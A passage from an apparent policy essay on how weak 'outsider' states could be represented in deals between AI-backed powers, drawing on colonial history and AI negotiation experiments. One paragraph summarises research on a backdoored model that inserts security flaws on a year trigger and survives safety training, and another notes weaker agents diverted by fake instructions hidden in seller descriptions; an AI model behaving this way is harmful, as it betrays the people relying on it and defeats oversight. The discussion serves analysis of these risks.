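The comparison measures the effect of partition only if divided and undivided homelands were otherwise alike. Michalopoulos and Papaioannou report that they were similar in several respects but differed in area and in their lakes and rivers. Area matters because a large homeland is more likely both to straddle a border and to contain a battle, so the analysis has to allow for it. Paine and colleagues object more generally to treating African borders as random. Europeans tended to draw them along water and the frontiers of old states, and people who lived on those frontiers may already have had more wars. Some of the measured harm may therefore have other causes. Partition probably still explains part of it, since neighbouring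 armies have an obvious reason to intervene where a people has relatives on both sides of a border.

Colonial powers could have avoided much of this harm. Moving a border fifty miles to keep a people together would often have meant giving up almost nothing, so by the same calculation as in deals X and Y, even slight concern for Africans should have been enough to move it. But the officials who drew the lines often didn't know whom they were dividing, and nobody at the negotiations was responsible for telling them. Superintelligent negotiators could easily prevent this kind of harm if their principals cared at all.

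### Munich

Czechoslovakia in 1938 had advantages that no Congolese chief had. It was a recognised democracy with a modern arms industry, mountain fortifications and an alliance with France, and it could mobilise more than a million men. On 29 and 30 September, Adolf Hitler, Neville Chamberlain, Édouard Daladier and Benito Mussolini met in Munich and decided the future of its border regions without it. Two Czechoslovak diplomats waited in a hotel until the British and French gave them the terms and a map.

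The four leaders agreed that Germany would occupy the Sudetenland, where about three million German speakers lived, in stages between 1 and 10 October. Czechoslovakia lost most of its fortifications along with the land. It got a seat on the commission that would fix the exact border, but only after the four powers had agreed to the transfer. The commission gave Germany nearly everything it asked for and dropped the local votes that the agreement had promised. Poland and Hungary then took parts of the country too. Britain and France had offered to guarantee what remained of Czechoslovakia, but they did not fight when German troops occupied Prague in March 1939.

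The Munich Agreement had the same structure as deal X. Germany got land from Czechoslovakia, and in return Britain and France got another year of peace. Czechoslovakia could refuse only by fighting Germany, and Britain and France made it clear that it would fight alone. Much of its apparent strength had come from its alliance with France, so when France changed its mind, Czechoslovakia had a much worse disagreement point (what it could expect without a deal). Middle powers that rely on an AI-backed ally today are in a position much more like Czechoslovakia's than the Congo's.

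Arguing from principle did not help Czechoslovakia, because the Allies had endorsed national self-determination after the First World War and many Sudeten Germans wanted to join Germany. Hitler could therefore present his demand as just, and Chamberlain could defend the deal at home as fair. Nobody at the talks represented the Czechs, Jews and anti-Nazi Germans who lived in the ceded districts.

Britain and France had also misjudged what they were giving away. Germany controlled the Czech arms factories after March 1939, and more than a tenth of the tanks with which it invaded France in 1940 were of Czech design. A power that trades away an outsider may be arming its rival, so it has a selfish reason for restraint even when the outsider can't resist alone.

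### The Chagos Islands

Britain and the United States wanted a military base in the Indian Ocean and chose Diego Garcia, the largest of the Chagos Islands. In 1965 Britain detached the islands from Mauritius, then its colony, and in 1966 it exchanged notes with the United States about the base. The Americans secretly paid for the arrangement by waiving up to $14 million in charges on Polaris missiles Britain was buying. Between 1,500 and 2,000 people lived on the islands, many of them descended from enslaved plantation workers. From 1967 to 1973 British officials removed them all to Mauritius and the Seychelles, where many lived in poverty. Official papers later showed that British officials had planned to describe the islanders as temporary workers, because the UN expected colonial governments to look after the interests of a settled population.

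Because Mauritius is a state, it could go to court over the islands. In 2019 the International Court of Justice advised that Britain should give them up, and the UN General Assembly agreed by 116 votes to 6, according to allAfrica's *Quand le droit se heurte à la puissance* (2026). On 22 May 2025 Britain signed a treaty that recognised Mauritian sovereignty over all the islands and kept the base for 99 years. Mauritius could resettle any island except Diego Garcia. It would also receive payments with a present value of about £3.4 billion by the British government's method, according to E-International Relations' *Will the Chagos Deal Survive?* (2026). Critics prefer to use the undiscounted total of £35 billion.

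The islanders were not a party to this treaty either. In January 2026 the House of Lords voted to require a referendum among Chagossians on the treaty's terms, and the House of Commons overturned the vote. Ministers argued that a referendum couldn't reopen an agreement two states had concluded. Chagossians disagree about the treaty. Some see it as their way home, while others would prefer British rule or object mainly because they weren't asked.

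The treaty was still not in force in late November 2026. The United States first welcomed it, then turned against it during quarrels with London over Greenland and Britain's refusal to allow attacks on Iran from the island, as the Institute for Security Studies explains in *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026). In February a spokesperson said Britain would not go ahead without American support, according to Reuters' *Britain has not paused Chagos Island deal ratification after US criticism* (2026). In April the government stopped the legislation.

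On 4 November the British and Mauritian prime ministers, Andy Burnham and Navin Ramgoolam, agreed only to work on a shared plan for the Chagos Archipelago by the end of the year (The Rio Times, *Mauritius and UK Set Year-End Chagos Plan*, 2026). Three weeks later the Mauritian foreign minister said that his government would otherwise have to choose "another course of action" (ANI, *Mauritius Sets December Deadline for Chagos Archipelago Agreement Deal*, 2026).

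Ramgoolam has told his parliament that two foreign states can't decide the future of a Mauritian territory by themselves, according to allAfrica's *Faute de ratification, Port-Louis pourrait saisir la justice* (2026). Chagossians could make the same complaint about Britain and Mauritius. International law helped Mauritius get Britain, its former colonial ruler, to sign a treaty that Britain had resisted for decades, but could not overcome an American objection.

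### How often states disappear

In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal counted roughly 200 states that existed at some time after 1816. Of these, 66 lost their independence to another state, about three-quarters of them by force. Before 1945, one state took over another by force about every three years. Many more peoples lost their independence than this count shows, because such lists include only states that outsiders recognised. They leave out most of the African polities that Europeans divided after the Berlin Conference.

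Fazal found that the states at greatest risk were *buffer states*, which lie between two rivals. Each rival might be content to leave the buffer alone if it were sure the other would too. Suppose that, for each power, an independent C is worth 10, taking C first is worth 5, and seeing the rival take C is worth −20. If p is the chance that the rival moves first, a power that waits can expect 10 − 30p. It does better by invading once p is above 1/6, even though both powers would prefer C to stay independent.

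Superintelligent AIs could help preserve a buffer, because the treaty-enforcing AI in *AI 2027* would let each power verify that the other was unable to move against it. But powers that trust each other can also agree to divide the buffer up. Russia, Prussia and Austria did this to Poland in three partitions between 1772 and 1795, until none of it was left.

Since 1945, states have very rarely been destroyed by force. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition restored Kuwait's independence within seven months. Fazal credits a norm against conquest, backed by the United States, though powerful countries have continued to overthrow governments they disliked. Other scholars point to nuclear weapons, to nationalism, which made occupied peoples harder to rule, or to the declining value of land compared with trade.

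Which explanation is right matters a good deal for outsiders. If conquest stopped mainly because occupation became too expensive, cheap robot police could make occupation affordable again. If American backing was decisive, the norm weakens when Washington loses interest in it, and President Trump has been pressing to acquire Greenland from Denmark, an ally.

In a 2020 article in *International Organization*, the political scientist Dan Altman showed that attempts to seize part of a state remained far more common after 1945 than earlier studies had recognised. Before 1945, governments often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area. Since then, they have more often seized a small region and gambled that the owner wouldn't fight over it. These regions increasingly have few inhabitants and no garrison. Altman concludes that governments feel more constrained about starting wars than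 about taking land. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 followed the older pattern. An asteroid or a patch of the Moon has no inhabitants and no garrison, so a norm that mainly restrains war would give an outsider's claim there little protection.

### Outsiders who kept their independence

Siam, now Thailand, survived as a buffer state between British Burma and French Indochina. In 1893 French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok, and Siam gave up most of what is now Laos. In January 1896 Britain and France agreed that neither would send troops into Siam's central river valley without the other's consent. The agreement protected Siam, which took no part in it. Siam still had to surrender more provinces to both powers, and by 1909 it had lost nearly half the land it once claimed, though it had controlled much of that land only loosely.

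Britain and France spared the centre of Siam mainly because each preferred a gap between their colonies to a shared border. King Chulalongkorn also gave them fewer excuses to intervene by bringing the provinces under central administration and reforming the courts. He hired a Belgian general adviser, Gustave Rolin-Jaequemyns, who had helped found the institute where European jurists were debating how to acquire African territory. A country that rents a superintelligent AI from one of the powers can't count on it to work in the country's interest, as Siam could with the first-rate European expertise it hired.

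Ethiopia kept its independence by force of arms. In 1889 its emperor, Menelik II, signed a treaty with Italy at Wuchale. The Italian text obliged him to conduct his foreign relations through Italy, while the Amharic text only allowed him to. Italy notified the other powers that it had a protectorate, citing Article 34 of the Berlin Act, and most accepted this. Menelik renounced the treaty, and on 1 March 1896 his army of about 100,000 destroyed an Italian force of fewer than 18,000 at Adwa. Italy recognised Ethiopian independence that October.

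Menelik had armed his men with modern rifles from France, Russia and Italy itself. The European powers had agreed in 1890 to restrict firearm sales in Africa, but Italy's rivals were happy to see it in difficulty. The nearest equivalent today would be an AI-backed power giving an outsider a superintelligent AI to weaken a competitor. That is conceivable, but the AI would be much harder to take back than a shipment of rifles, and the recipient might not stay friendly.

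The victory at Adwa protected Ethiopia only for a time. In 1906 Britain, France and Italy divided the country into zones of interest without Menelik's participation, and in 1935 Italy invaded again with aircraft and poison gas. Menelik's own armies also conquered large territories to the south, and like him, the peoples there had little say in the plans others made for their land.

Decolonisation reversed far more of the partition than Adwa did. The UN had 51 members in 1945 and 144 thirty years later, and most of the new members were former colonies. The Second World War had exhausted the European empires. The United States and the Soviet Union were competing for allies and disliked the old colonial system, and in 1949 American threats to cut aid helped push the Netherlands out of Indonesia. Colonial subjects also had more leverage than in 1885, because Europeans ran their colonies with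 local soldiers, clerks, railwaymen and miners, who could strike, desert or rebel. By 1960 holding a colony against its people's will was expensive and embarrassing. In December of that year the UN General Assembly declared by 89 votes to none that all peoples have a right to self-determination.

That right mostly went to whole colonies rather than to the peoples inside them, so many of those peoples remained outsiders after independence. In 1964 African governments agreed to respect the borders they had inherited, because almost all of them had something to lose if borders became negotiable. Homelands that colonial borders had split stayed split, and their people depended on governments that often discriminated against them.

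### How far the comparison carries

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that if only one country had superintelligence, it could overwhelm the others much as the Conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. The comparison assumes a single winner, whereas Berlin and Munich are closer to a multipolar scenario. The Spanish were also less dominant than it implies. Hernán Cortés besieged the Aztec capital in 1521 with roughly a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, above all from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. Smallpox had already killed a large part of the city's population. Because Spain needed the Tlaxcalans, it granted them privileges and a degree of self-government that partly survived until Mexican independence.

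An AI-backed power might not need local allies, as Cortés needed Tlaxcala. Leopold's army in the Congo consisted mostly of African soldiers under European officers, and it mutinied several times. Robots controlled by an aligned AI would not mutiny. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI agents to rival a skilled workforce, "effectively turning capital into labor". If so, strikes and desertion, which made empires expensive to keep, would lose most of their effect.

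Being needed harmed people in the Congo, though, because Leopold's officials terrorised them into gathering rubber. A power with robots would have no use for forced labour, but it would also lose nothing by moving people out of its way. The planners of the military base on Diego Garcia, in the Chagos Islands, wanted the island and had no use for the islanders, so they removed them. The Chagos case is probably a better guide than the Congo to what would happen to outsiders living on a site that an AI-backed power wants. It is also less lurid, since the governments responsible were democracies that considered themselves law-abiding.

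African rulers had some influence on borders because Europeans knew little about the land and needed treaties and local knowledge to support their claims against one another, which they spent decades collecting. An AI-backed power with satellites and good records could know who lives where, and what lies under the ground, better than the local government does. That knowledge could help it avoid careless harm, but outsiders would have one less thing to bargain with.

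Other differences favour today's outsiders. They have embassies, UN votes and, in some cases, strong armies. No government could now openly call a conference to divide up inhabited countries, as one did in 1884 with little scandal. For eighty years, the norm against conquest has protected many countries too weak to defend themselves. But it developed while major powers wanted it and conquest was expensive, and nobody knows how well it would hold if either condition changed.

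Abundance could also weaken the motive for taking land, since a power that can mine asteroids has less reason to covet Congolese cobalt. The scramble for Africa gives this hope only limited support, because Europeans took a good deal of land they had no use for. In 1890 Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, joked in the House of Lords that the Saharan territory France had just gained was what farmers would call "very light" land. Governments often claimed such land to keep a rival out, or to stop the rival from closing it to trade. AI-backed powers that feared each other might claim whole regions of space for the same reasons, however much they already had.

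Outsiders might also have much less time to respond. Menelik had almost seven years between the treaty of Wuchale and the battle of Adwa, and he spent much of it buying rifles. Chulalongkorn reformed his administration over decades. An outsider that learned of a deal between superintelligent AIs might have only weeks before the AIs had carried out most of it.

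## Letting someone else's AI or a trustee speak for the outsider

An outsider with only weeks to respond couldn't build its own AI, so it would need a rented AI, a friendly government or an international body to act as its proxy. A good proxy has to know what the people it represents want, stay loyal to them when its interests conflict with theirs, and have enough power to change the outcome. Those people also need a way to correct or remove the proxy, in case they were wrong to trust it.

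### Burke and the American colonists

The politician Edmund Burke gave the best-known defence of unelected representatives in a 1792 letter to Sir Hercules Langrishe, a member of the Irish parliament. Burke called representation *virtual* when spokesmen share "a communion of interests, and a sympathy in feelings and desires" with people who never chose them. He thought it could be better than election, since voters make mistakes, but that it wouldn't last without "a substratum in the actual", meaning that the group needed some real votes. Irish Catholics, who were most of the population, had none, and Burke argued that they should get some. The Irish parliament gave many of them the vote the next year.

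British officials used the idea less carefully in 1765, when Parliament taxed the American colonies through the Stamp Act. Thomas Whately, who helped draft it, argued that Parliament virtually represented the colonists, just as it represented the majority of Britons, who couldn't vote. Daniel Dulany, a Maryland lawyer, replied that non-voters in England paid the same taxes as voters and members of Parliament, so an oppressive tax would also hurt the people who imposed it. A tax on Americans, he argued, cost those people nothing and could even reduce their own taxes. Parliament repealed the Act in 1766, after the colonists boycotted British goods and British merchants complained about the lost trade. Burke himself later mocked the claim that virtual representation could extend to America.

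Dulany's argument suggests judging a proxy's loyalty by whether it suffers when the people it represents suffer. If Malawi signed a bad treaty on the advice of a rented AI, the AI's owner would lose almost nothing.

### Trustees with interests of their own

After the First World War the victors divided Germany's colonies and the Ottoman Empire's Arab provinces among themselves as *mandates* of the League of Nations. The League's Covenant called the wellbeing of the inhabitants "a sacred trust of civilisation". The mandate system went further than the colonial promises of protection made at Berlin, because a Permanent Mandates Commission in Geneva read annual reports from the ruling governments and questioned their officials. Most of the Commission's members came from countries that held no mandate.

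From 1923 the inhabitants could petition the Commission, but only through the government they were complaining about, which added its comments. The Commission didn't visit the territories or hear petitioners in person. In 1928 it considered a petition against New Zealand's rule in Western Samoa, signed by nearly 8,000 Samoans, most of the territory's adult men. It sided with New Zealand. The next year New Zealand police fired on a peaceful procession in Apia and killed as many as eleven people.

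The Samoans had told the Commission what they wanted, but it depended on New Zealand for information about conditions in Samoa. It couldn't overrule a government, and the Samoans had no way to replace it. The historian Susan Pedersen, in *The Guardians* (2015), credits the Commission mainly with making empires justify themselves in public. The Samoans got relief when New Zealand's voters elected a Labour government in 1935, mostly for reasons unrelated to Samoa. The new government made peace with the protest movement, and Western Samoa became independent in 1962.

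Australia was the trustee for Nauru, a small Pacific island rich in phosphate, under a mandate it ran on behalf of itself, Britain and New Zealand. The three governments also owned the mining business and sold the phosphate to their own farmers at cost, well below the world price, while Nauruans received a small royalty. The officials knew that Nauruans wanted more for it but put their own countries first, and Nauruans couldn't dismiss them.

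Nauru became independent in 1968, after miners had stripped about a third of the island. In 1989 it sued Australia in the International Court of Justice for the cost of restoring the land. It could sue only because it was now a state and Australia had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance. The court ruled in 1992 that the case could go ahead, and in 1993 Australia settled for A$107 million, with A$50 million of that spread over twenty years. Britain and New Zealand each contributed A$12 million.

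The United States has long held land and money in trust for Native Americans. From 1887 it divided many reservations into individual plots and leased them for grazing, timber and oil. It was supposed to pass the income to the owners, but its records were so bad that it couldn't say how much it owed to whom. Elouise Cobell, a banker from the Blackfeet Nation in Montana, sued in 1996 on behalf of several hundred thousand account holders. Three years later a judge held two cabinet secretaries in contempt for failing to produce documents. The government settled in 2009 for $3.4 billion, of which $1.9 billion was for buying back land that inheritance had split into tiny shares.

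Here the trustee didn't know even the basics of what its beneficiaries owned, and they couldn't dismiss it. But unlike the Samoans and the colonial Nauruans, they could go to independent judges who could give orders to their trustee. A tribe can still lose in those courts when its trustee has another client. In 1913 the government went to court over the Truckee River in Nevada, claiming water both for the Pyramid Lake Paiute reservation and for an irrigation project it was building upstream. The project got far more. The government later asked for enough water to save the tribe's fishery, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the earlier result bound the tribe, despite the government's conflict of interest.

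### Renting a frontier model

Suppose Malawi's foreign ministry rents a superintelligent AI from an American company and asks how a treaty between the United States and China would affect Malawians. The AI could find out what Malawians want better than the Mandates Commission could, since it could read every relevant document and interview millions of people in Chichewa. It would probably be loyal on most questions, such as how to control malaria, because the company has no reason to give Malawi bad advice on them.

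When the ministry negotiates the treaty itself, the other side may be the AI's owner or the owner's government. The ministry is then in a similar position to the Samoan petitioners, since everything it tells the AI passes through servers that the other side may be able to read. It also may not get the owner's best system. The National's *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI* (2026) reported that in the summer, for the first time, Anthropic did not give Britain's government AI-testing institute access to its latest model. If a close ally's safety testers can go without access, a ministry in Lilongwe can hardly expect to get the model that the White House uses.

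The ministry can cancel its subscription, but it can't inspect the AI or undo a change to it. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, point out that even a country that starts with its own model can gradually lose control of it, because updates, further training on users' feedback and connections to foreign services all change how the model behaves. They think India lacks a coordinated way to check such changes. A renter has even less control, and the supplier can cut off its access, as foreign users of Anthropic's models found in June.

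### Whether competition would make rented AIs loyal

A ministry that distrusts one AI supplier could consult several. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) proved that this can work well even if none of the AIs is aligned with the user.

The main example is a doctor who consults AIs that drug companies own or sponsor. Suppose drug X would do a patient 6 units of good and drug Y would do 4. The maker of X also cares about sales, so it values a prescription of X at 9 and of Y at 1. The maker of Y values them at 3 and 7. Both companies are biased, but the biases cancel when their values are averaged, giving 6 for X and 4 for Y, the same as the benefit to the patient.

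The general condition is that some weighted average of the providers' values matches the user's values, give or take a constant and an error of at most ε. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, and all values run from 0 to 1. Each provider first fixes how its AI will behave, and the user then picks the AI that serves her best. The theorem is that in every *Nash equilibrium*, where no provider can do better by changing its own AI alone, the user ends up within 2ε of what a perfectly loyal AI would have given her.

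To prove this, suppose the user is doing worse than that. Any provider could then switch to offering a perfectly loyal AI, and she would choose it. If no provider switches, each must like the present outcome at least as much as the one that is best for her. The present outcome must then also score at least as high on the weighted average of their preferences. But that average matches the user's own preferences, apart from the error, and she prefers the other outcome, so she can't be doing worse than that.

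Suppose two AI-backed powers both want C to sign away some land. Signing is worth 1 to each power and 0 to C, while refusing is worth 0 to each power and 1 to C. Any weighted average of the powers' values ranks signing above refusing, so it can't match C's values. The error is 1, and a promise that C will end up within 2 × 1 of the best result guarantees nothing on a scale from 0 to 1. If the powers are instead indifferent to what happens to C, any weighted average of their values is indifferent too. The error is then 0.5, and a promise to come within 2 × 0.5 of the best result still guarantees nothing, because it covers the whole scale.

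A provider's indifference to C's decision may matter less in practice than in the theorem. Collina and colleagues assume that a provider cares only about what the user does, whereas a real company also wants the user's money. If it has nothing at stake in C's decision, a subscription fee is reason enough to give honest advice. But if every provider would gain from C's mistake, C gets honest advice only if at least one of them values the fee more than that gain. That is plausible in a dispute over a customs form but very unlikely in a treaty about land or space.

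The result is therefore most useful to outsiders on questions that divide the powers. An American and a Chinese AI would each readily point out the flaws in the other side's offer. Kazakhstan is well placed to hear from both. Its AI minister visited Washington in June 2026 to join Pax Silica, and three weeks later the country became a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organisation, according to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*. If Washington makes such countries choose a side, they lose the other side's advice as well as its competing offer.

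The theorem also assumes that the user can work out which AI serves her best and make the best use of it, which Collina and colleagues acknowledge is a lot to assume. A ministry can test an adviser on a thousand tax questions with known answers, but a treaty with a superintelligent power comes up once. An adviser could be honest for years and mislead the ministry only about the treaty.

Their experiments support the condition in a favorable case. They wrote 100 variations of one prompt, each meant to capture the same person's moral judgement, and had a language model score 1,000 situations under each. The best weighted mixture had about 52 percent less error than the best single version. For movie ratings, the reduction was more than 70 percent. But every version was written to imitate the same tastes, so the experiments don't cover powers that want C's land, whose preferences aren't just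 inaccurate versions of C's.

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), a sequel, covers many users at once. The guarantee now requires that each provider's values divide into separate parts, one for each user, and that each user's interests lie within the mix of the parts that concern her. If providers can give every user a different AI, each user does about as well as with a loyal one that knows only what all the providers know. If everyone must get the same AI, the guarantee can fail, because a provider may withhold information from everybody when it dislikes what a few users would do with it. Collina and colleagues construct a case in which the AIs reveal essentially nothing useful. They also tested the condition on survey data, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers, and found that some groups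 were harder to match than others. An outsider whose views are rare among AI companies would probably be hard to match too.

### Running an open-weight model

An *open-weight* model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Malawi could keep a copy on its own machines, where no supplier could read its questions, change the model or switch it off. It could also retrain the model or go back to an older version. Of all the AI options, this gives an outsider the most control over its proxy.

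An outsider that relies on someone else's AI can't be sure of its loyalty, because the developer could have trained hidden behaviour into the model. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write safe code when its instructions said the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when they said 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour. Similarly, a model could represent a country faithfully until it recognised a particular negotiation. Even the best laboratories find this difficult to check for.

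Open-weight models are also weaker than the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 from scores on many benchmarks that they had trailed by about three months on average. That estimate is a year old, and it counts from a closed model's release, so it leaves out any time that a company uses a model privately first.

A three-month lag is a small handicap today, but at the pace of research in *AI 2027*, it would equal about fifty years of unaided human work. Malawi would also need enough chips to run the model at a useful speed. A government that treats superintelligence as a weapon is unlikely to let a company publish one, so new open models may stop appearing when outsiders need them most.

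### What a weaker negotiator costs

A few experiments have measured what happens when people's AIs differ in ability. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic set up a market where its employees traded their belongings through AI agents. Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they would sell and buy, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's chat system without consulting anyone. In the run whose deals were honored, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

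Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the average price was about $20. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

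The people who did worse hardly noticed. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals made by Opus at 4.05 and those made by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. These people could also compare results from all four runs, while someone in a real market would see only one.

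The agents also had incomplete information about their users. One employee's agent guessed his tastes correctly but bought him a snowboard he already owned.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used simulated customers and more expensive goods. Nine language models bargained as both buyers and sellers over 50 items sampled from a set of 100 real electronic devices, vehicles and homes. The buyer's budget ranged from 20 percent above the retail price to 20 percent below the seller's estimated cost. Compared with deals where DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, a weaker model paid 1 to 2 percent more as the buyer and got 7 to 14 percent less as the seller.

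Those figures refer to the price, so the percentage loss of profit would be larger. If an item costs the seller $75 and a strong agent sells it for $94, a price 14 percent lower cuts the profit from $19 to about $6. Some weak agents also broke their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, exceeded its budget in nearly 12 percent of cases, compared with under 2 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Other buyers told the seller their budget and then agreed to pay more than the retail price.

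An AI agent buying on someone's behalf can favor the fastest seller over the best one. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all run by AI agents. The customers' agents took the first offer they received between 60 and 100 percent of the time, which gave the fastest business an advantage of 10 to 30 times over a slower one. They made worse purchases when shown more businesses. When businesses hid fake instructions in their descriptions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but some weaker models often sent all their payments to those businesses.

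The models in these experiments are old by now, and a newer agent might wait for a second offer. But with superintelligent AI, a better negotiator should still get a better price, and the other side may not realise it. The gap between a superintelligent AI and a rented or outdated one could be much wider than the gap between Opus and Haiku.

But all three markets protected the weaker party in ways that AI-backed powers might not, since both sides had to agree to every deal and nobody could take the snowboard by force. An outsider with those protections is in the same position as C with its mineral. C's payment could fall anywhere from 0 to 20, and a good negotiator might raise it from 1 to 10. If the powers can take C's land without its consent, C is a null player, and even a brilliant advocate has nothing to bargain with. The advocate could still appeal to the powers' conscience or find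 them a better plan that also spares C.

### An AI shared among middle powers

Middle powers could build an AI together and have it speak for all of them. In October 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called for like-minded countries to form coalitions to build AI as well as govern it, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) suggests that members share the expensive first stage of training. By its count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Institutes in Canada, France, Germany and Sweden helped write the plan, which warns that "the window is closing" as training costs rise.

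The projects under way are much smaller. *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) describes efforts by countries from Canada to the United Arab Emirates to offer alternatives to American and Chinese systems. Project Tapestry, a consortium with partners in India, Vietnam, Japan and elsewhere, is meant to let members train models jointly while each keeps its data at home. According to the AI Alliance's press release *Project Tapestry expands sovereign artificial intelligence network to Vietnam and India* (2026), two trials have coordinated training across four sites. In one, an Indian and an Australian group trained a model together without moving their data. This approach helps with knowledge, since members can teach the model languages and customs that American companies neglect, but the release doesn't claim that the model comes close to the frontier.

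Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) takes Airbus as its precedent, because no single European company could compete with Boeing and a joint one eventually did. But an airline only needs Airbus to build good aircraft, whereas the members of a shared AI would also need it to follow their orders, which will sometimes conflict. Suppose ten countries share an AI, and a power offers a deal in which nine of them gain 5 each and the tenth loses 40. The deal passes a majority vote, and it also passes if the AI adds up gains and losses, since 45 is more than 40. The tenth country then has the same problem inside the coalition that C has outside it. A veto would protect it, but then each of the ten could block every other deal until the rest gave it something in return.

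Members would often disagree. Even European Union governments, which already share a parliament and a court, have done so. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* notes that France at first opposed the EU's entry into Pax Silica.

If a shared project did succeed, its members might find it hard to control. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which considers a single worldwide project, warns that such a project could become powerful compared with any one of its member states. Letting each member keep a working copy of the AI would help, since a country that lost a vote could leave and still have an adviser. But that country would need its own data centre to run the copy, and each copy would give thieves another chance to steal the AI. Countries that never joined would have one more AI-backed power to deal with. If Canada, Germany and Japan ran the project, for example, nothing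 would oblige them to speak for Malawi.

### A neutral body, or a power's own AI

An international body could represent outsiders who can't join any club, but the proposals of 2026 don't go that far. The UN body that 22 leaders called for in September would set standards and check compliance. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the leaders also want countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted testing. This would give outsiders better information but wouldn't give them an advocate.

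MIRI's draft treaty against superintelligence is more explicit about who would decide. The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council, which could later admit states with significant power or specific leverage over AI development. MIRI wants few members so that the council can respond quickly, which is a reasonable concern if the danger is as great as MIRI thinks. But this rule would exclude countries that have nothing to bargain with.

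A neutral advocate would need its own superintelligent AI and chips to run it on. If one of the powers supplied them, that power could also withdraw them. The advocate would also need a formal right, such as the right to see draft agreements before the powers sign them, or to delay a deal until it has reported on the harm to outsiders. Even the right to see drafts, the weaker of the two, would help C with deal X, in which each power gains 2 and C loses 40. A power that cares slightly about C would then know the harm it was about to do, and C would have time to make an offer.

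A cheaper option is for a power to assign one copy of its own AI to argue for the outsiders. American criminal courts already do something somewhat similar, since the government pays both the prosecutor and the lawyer for a defendant who can't afford one. Public defenders often have far too many clients, but many still serve them well. They can do so because a judge who works for neither side runs the trial, clients can reject plea bargains, and professional rules forbid defenders from passing on what clients tell them.

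The AI advocate would need similar protections. Its owner would have to train it to put outsiders first and isolate it from the copy negotiating for the power. Outsiders would need a way to check that the owner had done both. Without these protections, the advocate would be like the government lawyers who claimed the Truckee's water for both a tribe and an irrigation project. Disloyalty may be hard for outsiders to detect, since even an AI's owner can miss it, as Beijing does in the scenario *AI 2027*.

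A sincere AI advocate might know outsiders' interests better than any human envoy and argue for them well. It would still depend on the powers being willing to listen, so it would help most where they have some concern for outsiders but lack information. The colonial officials who cut homelands in two without knowing who lived there might have listened to one. An advocate would probably have made less difference to the planners who emptied Diego Garcia, because they already knew about the islanders.

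### Governments that misrepresent their own people

Most of these proposals treat a country's government as the representative of its people. For a stateless or persecuted minority, this arrangement can be worse than having no proxy. An AI that served Myanmar's government perfectly, for example, would argue against the Rohingya.

Rulers can also sell what belongs to the people they govern. By international custom, whoever controls a country can sell its resources and borrow in its name. The philosopher Thomas Pogge argues that this rewards people for seizing power. In the running example, C's mineral earned it 6.67. If C's ruler will sign for a private payment of 1, the powers save 5.67 by dealing with him alone. A superintelligent negotiator would be good at finding such rulers and working out their price. Elected governments can fail too. After independence, Nauru's leaders lost most of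 a phosphate trust fund once worth more than A$1 billion, partly by investing in a West End musical about Leonardo da Vinci that soon closed.

Occasionally an unrelated state speaks up for the outsider. In 2019 The Gambia, a small West African country, accused Myanmar at the International Court of Justice of genocide against the Rohingya. Its justice minister had worked on prosecutions for the Rwandan genocide and had met Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, so The Gambia knew the case well. It also had no obvious conflict of interest, although the Rohingya hadn't chosen it and couldn't dismiss it. In January 2020 the court ordered Myanmar to prevent genocidal acts. The court couldn't enforce the order, and around a million refugees remained in Bangladesh.

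AI could make it easier to go around a bad government. A power or an international body could use it to interview a country's people directly, in their own languages, and compare their answers with what their government claims they want. Citizens with an AI on their phones could ask what their ruler has just signed. Both depend on people being able to speak freely, and the ruler may run the phone network. If he also has an AI that can read every message, people who complain about their representative take a serious risk.

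## How rights promised to weak states by treaty have held

An outsider that can't trust any proxy might prefer an entitlement guaranteed before the bargaining starts. Strong states have often made such promises to weak ones by treaty. Some have lasted for decades, while others failed as soon as keeping them became burdensome.

### What a treaty can do for a country that didn't sign it

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which a UN conference adopted in 1969, contains the main rules for treaties between states. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without that state's consent. Article 35 requires the third state to accept any obligation expressly and in writing. Rights are easier to gain. If the parties intend to give the third state a right, Article 36 presumes that it consents unless it indicates otherwise.

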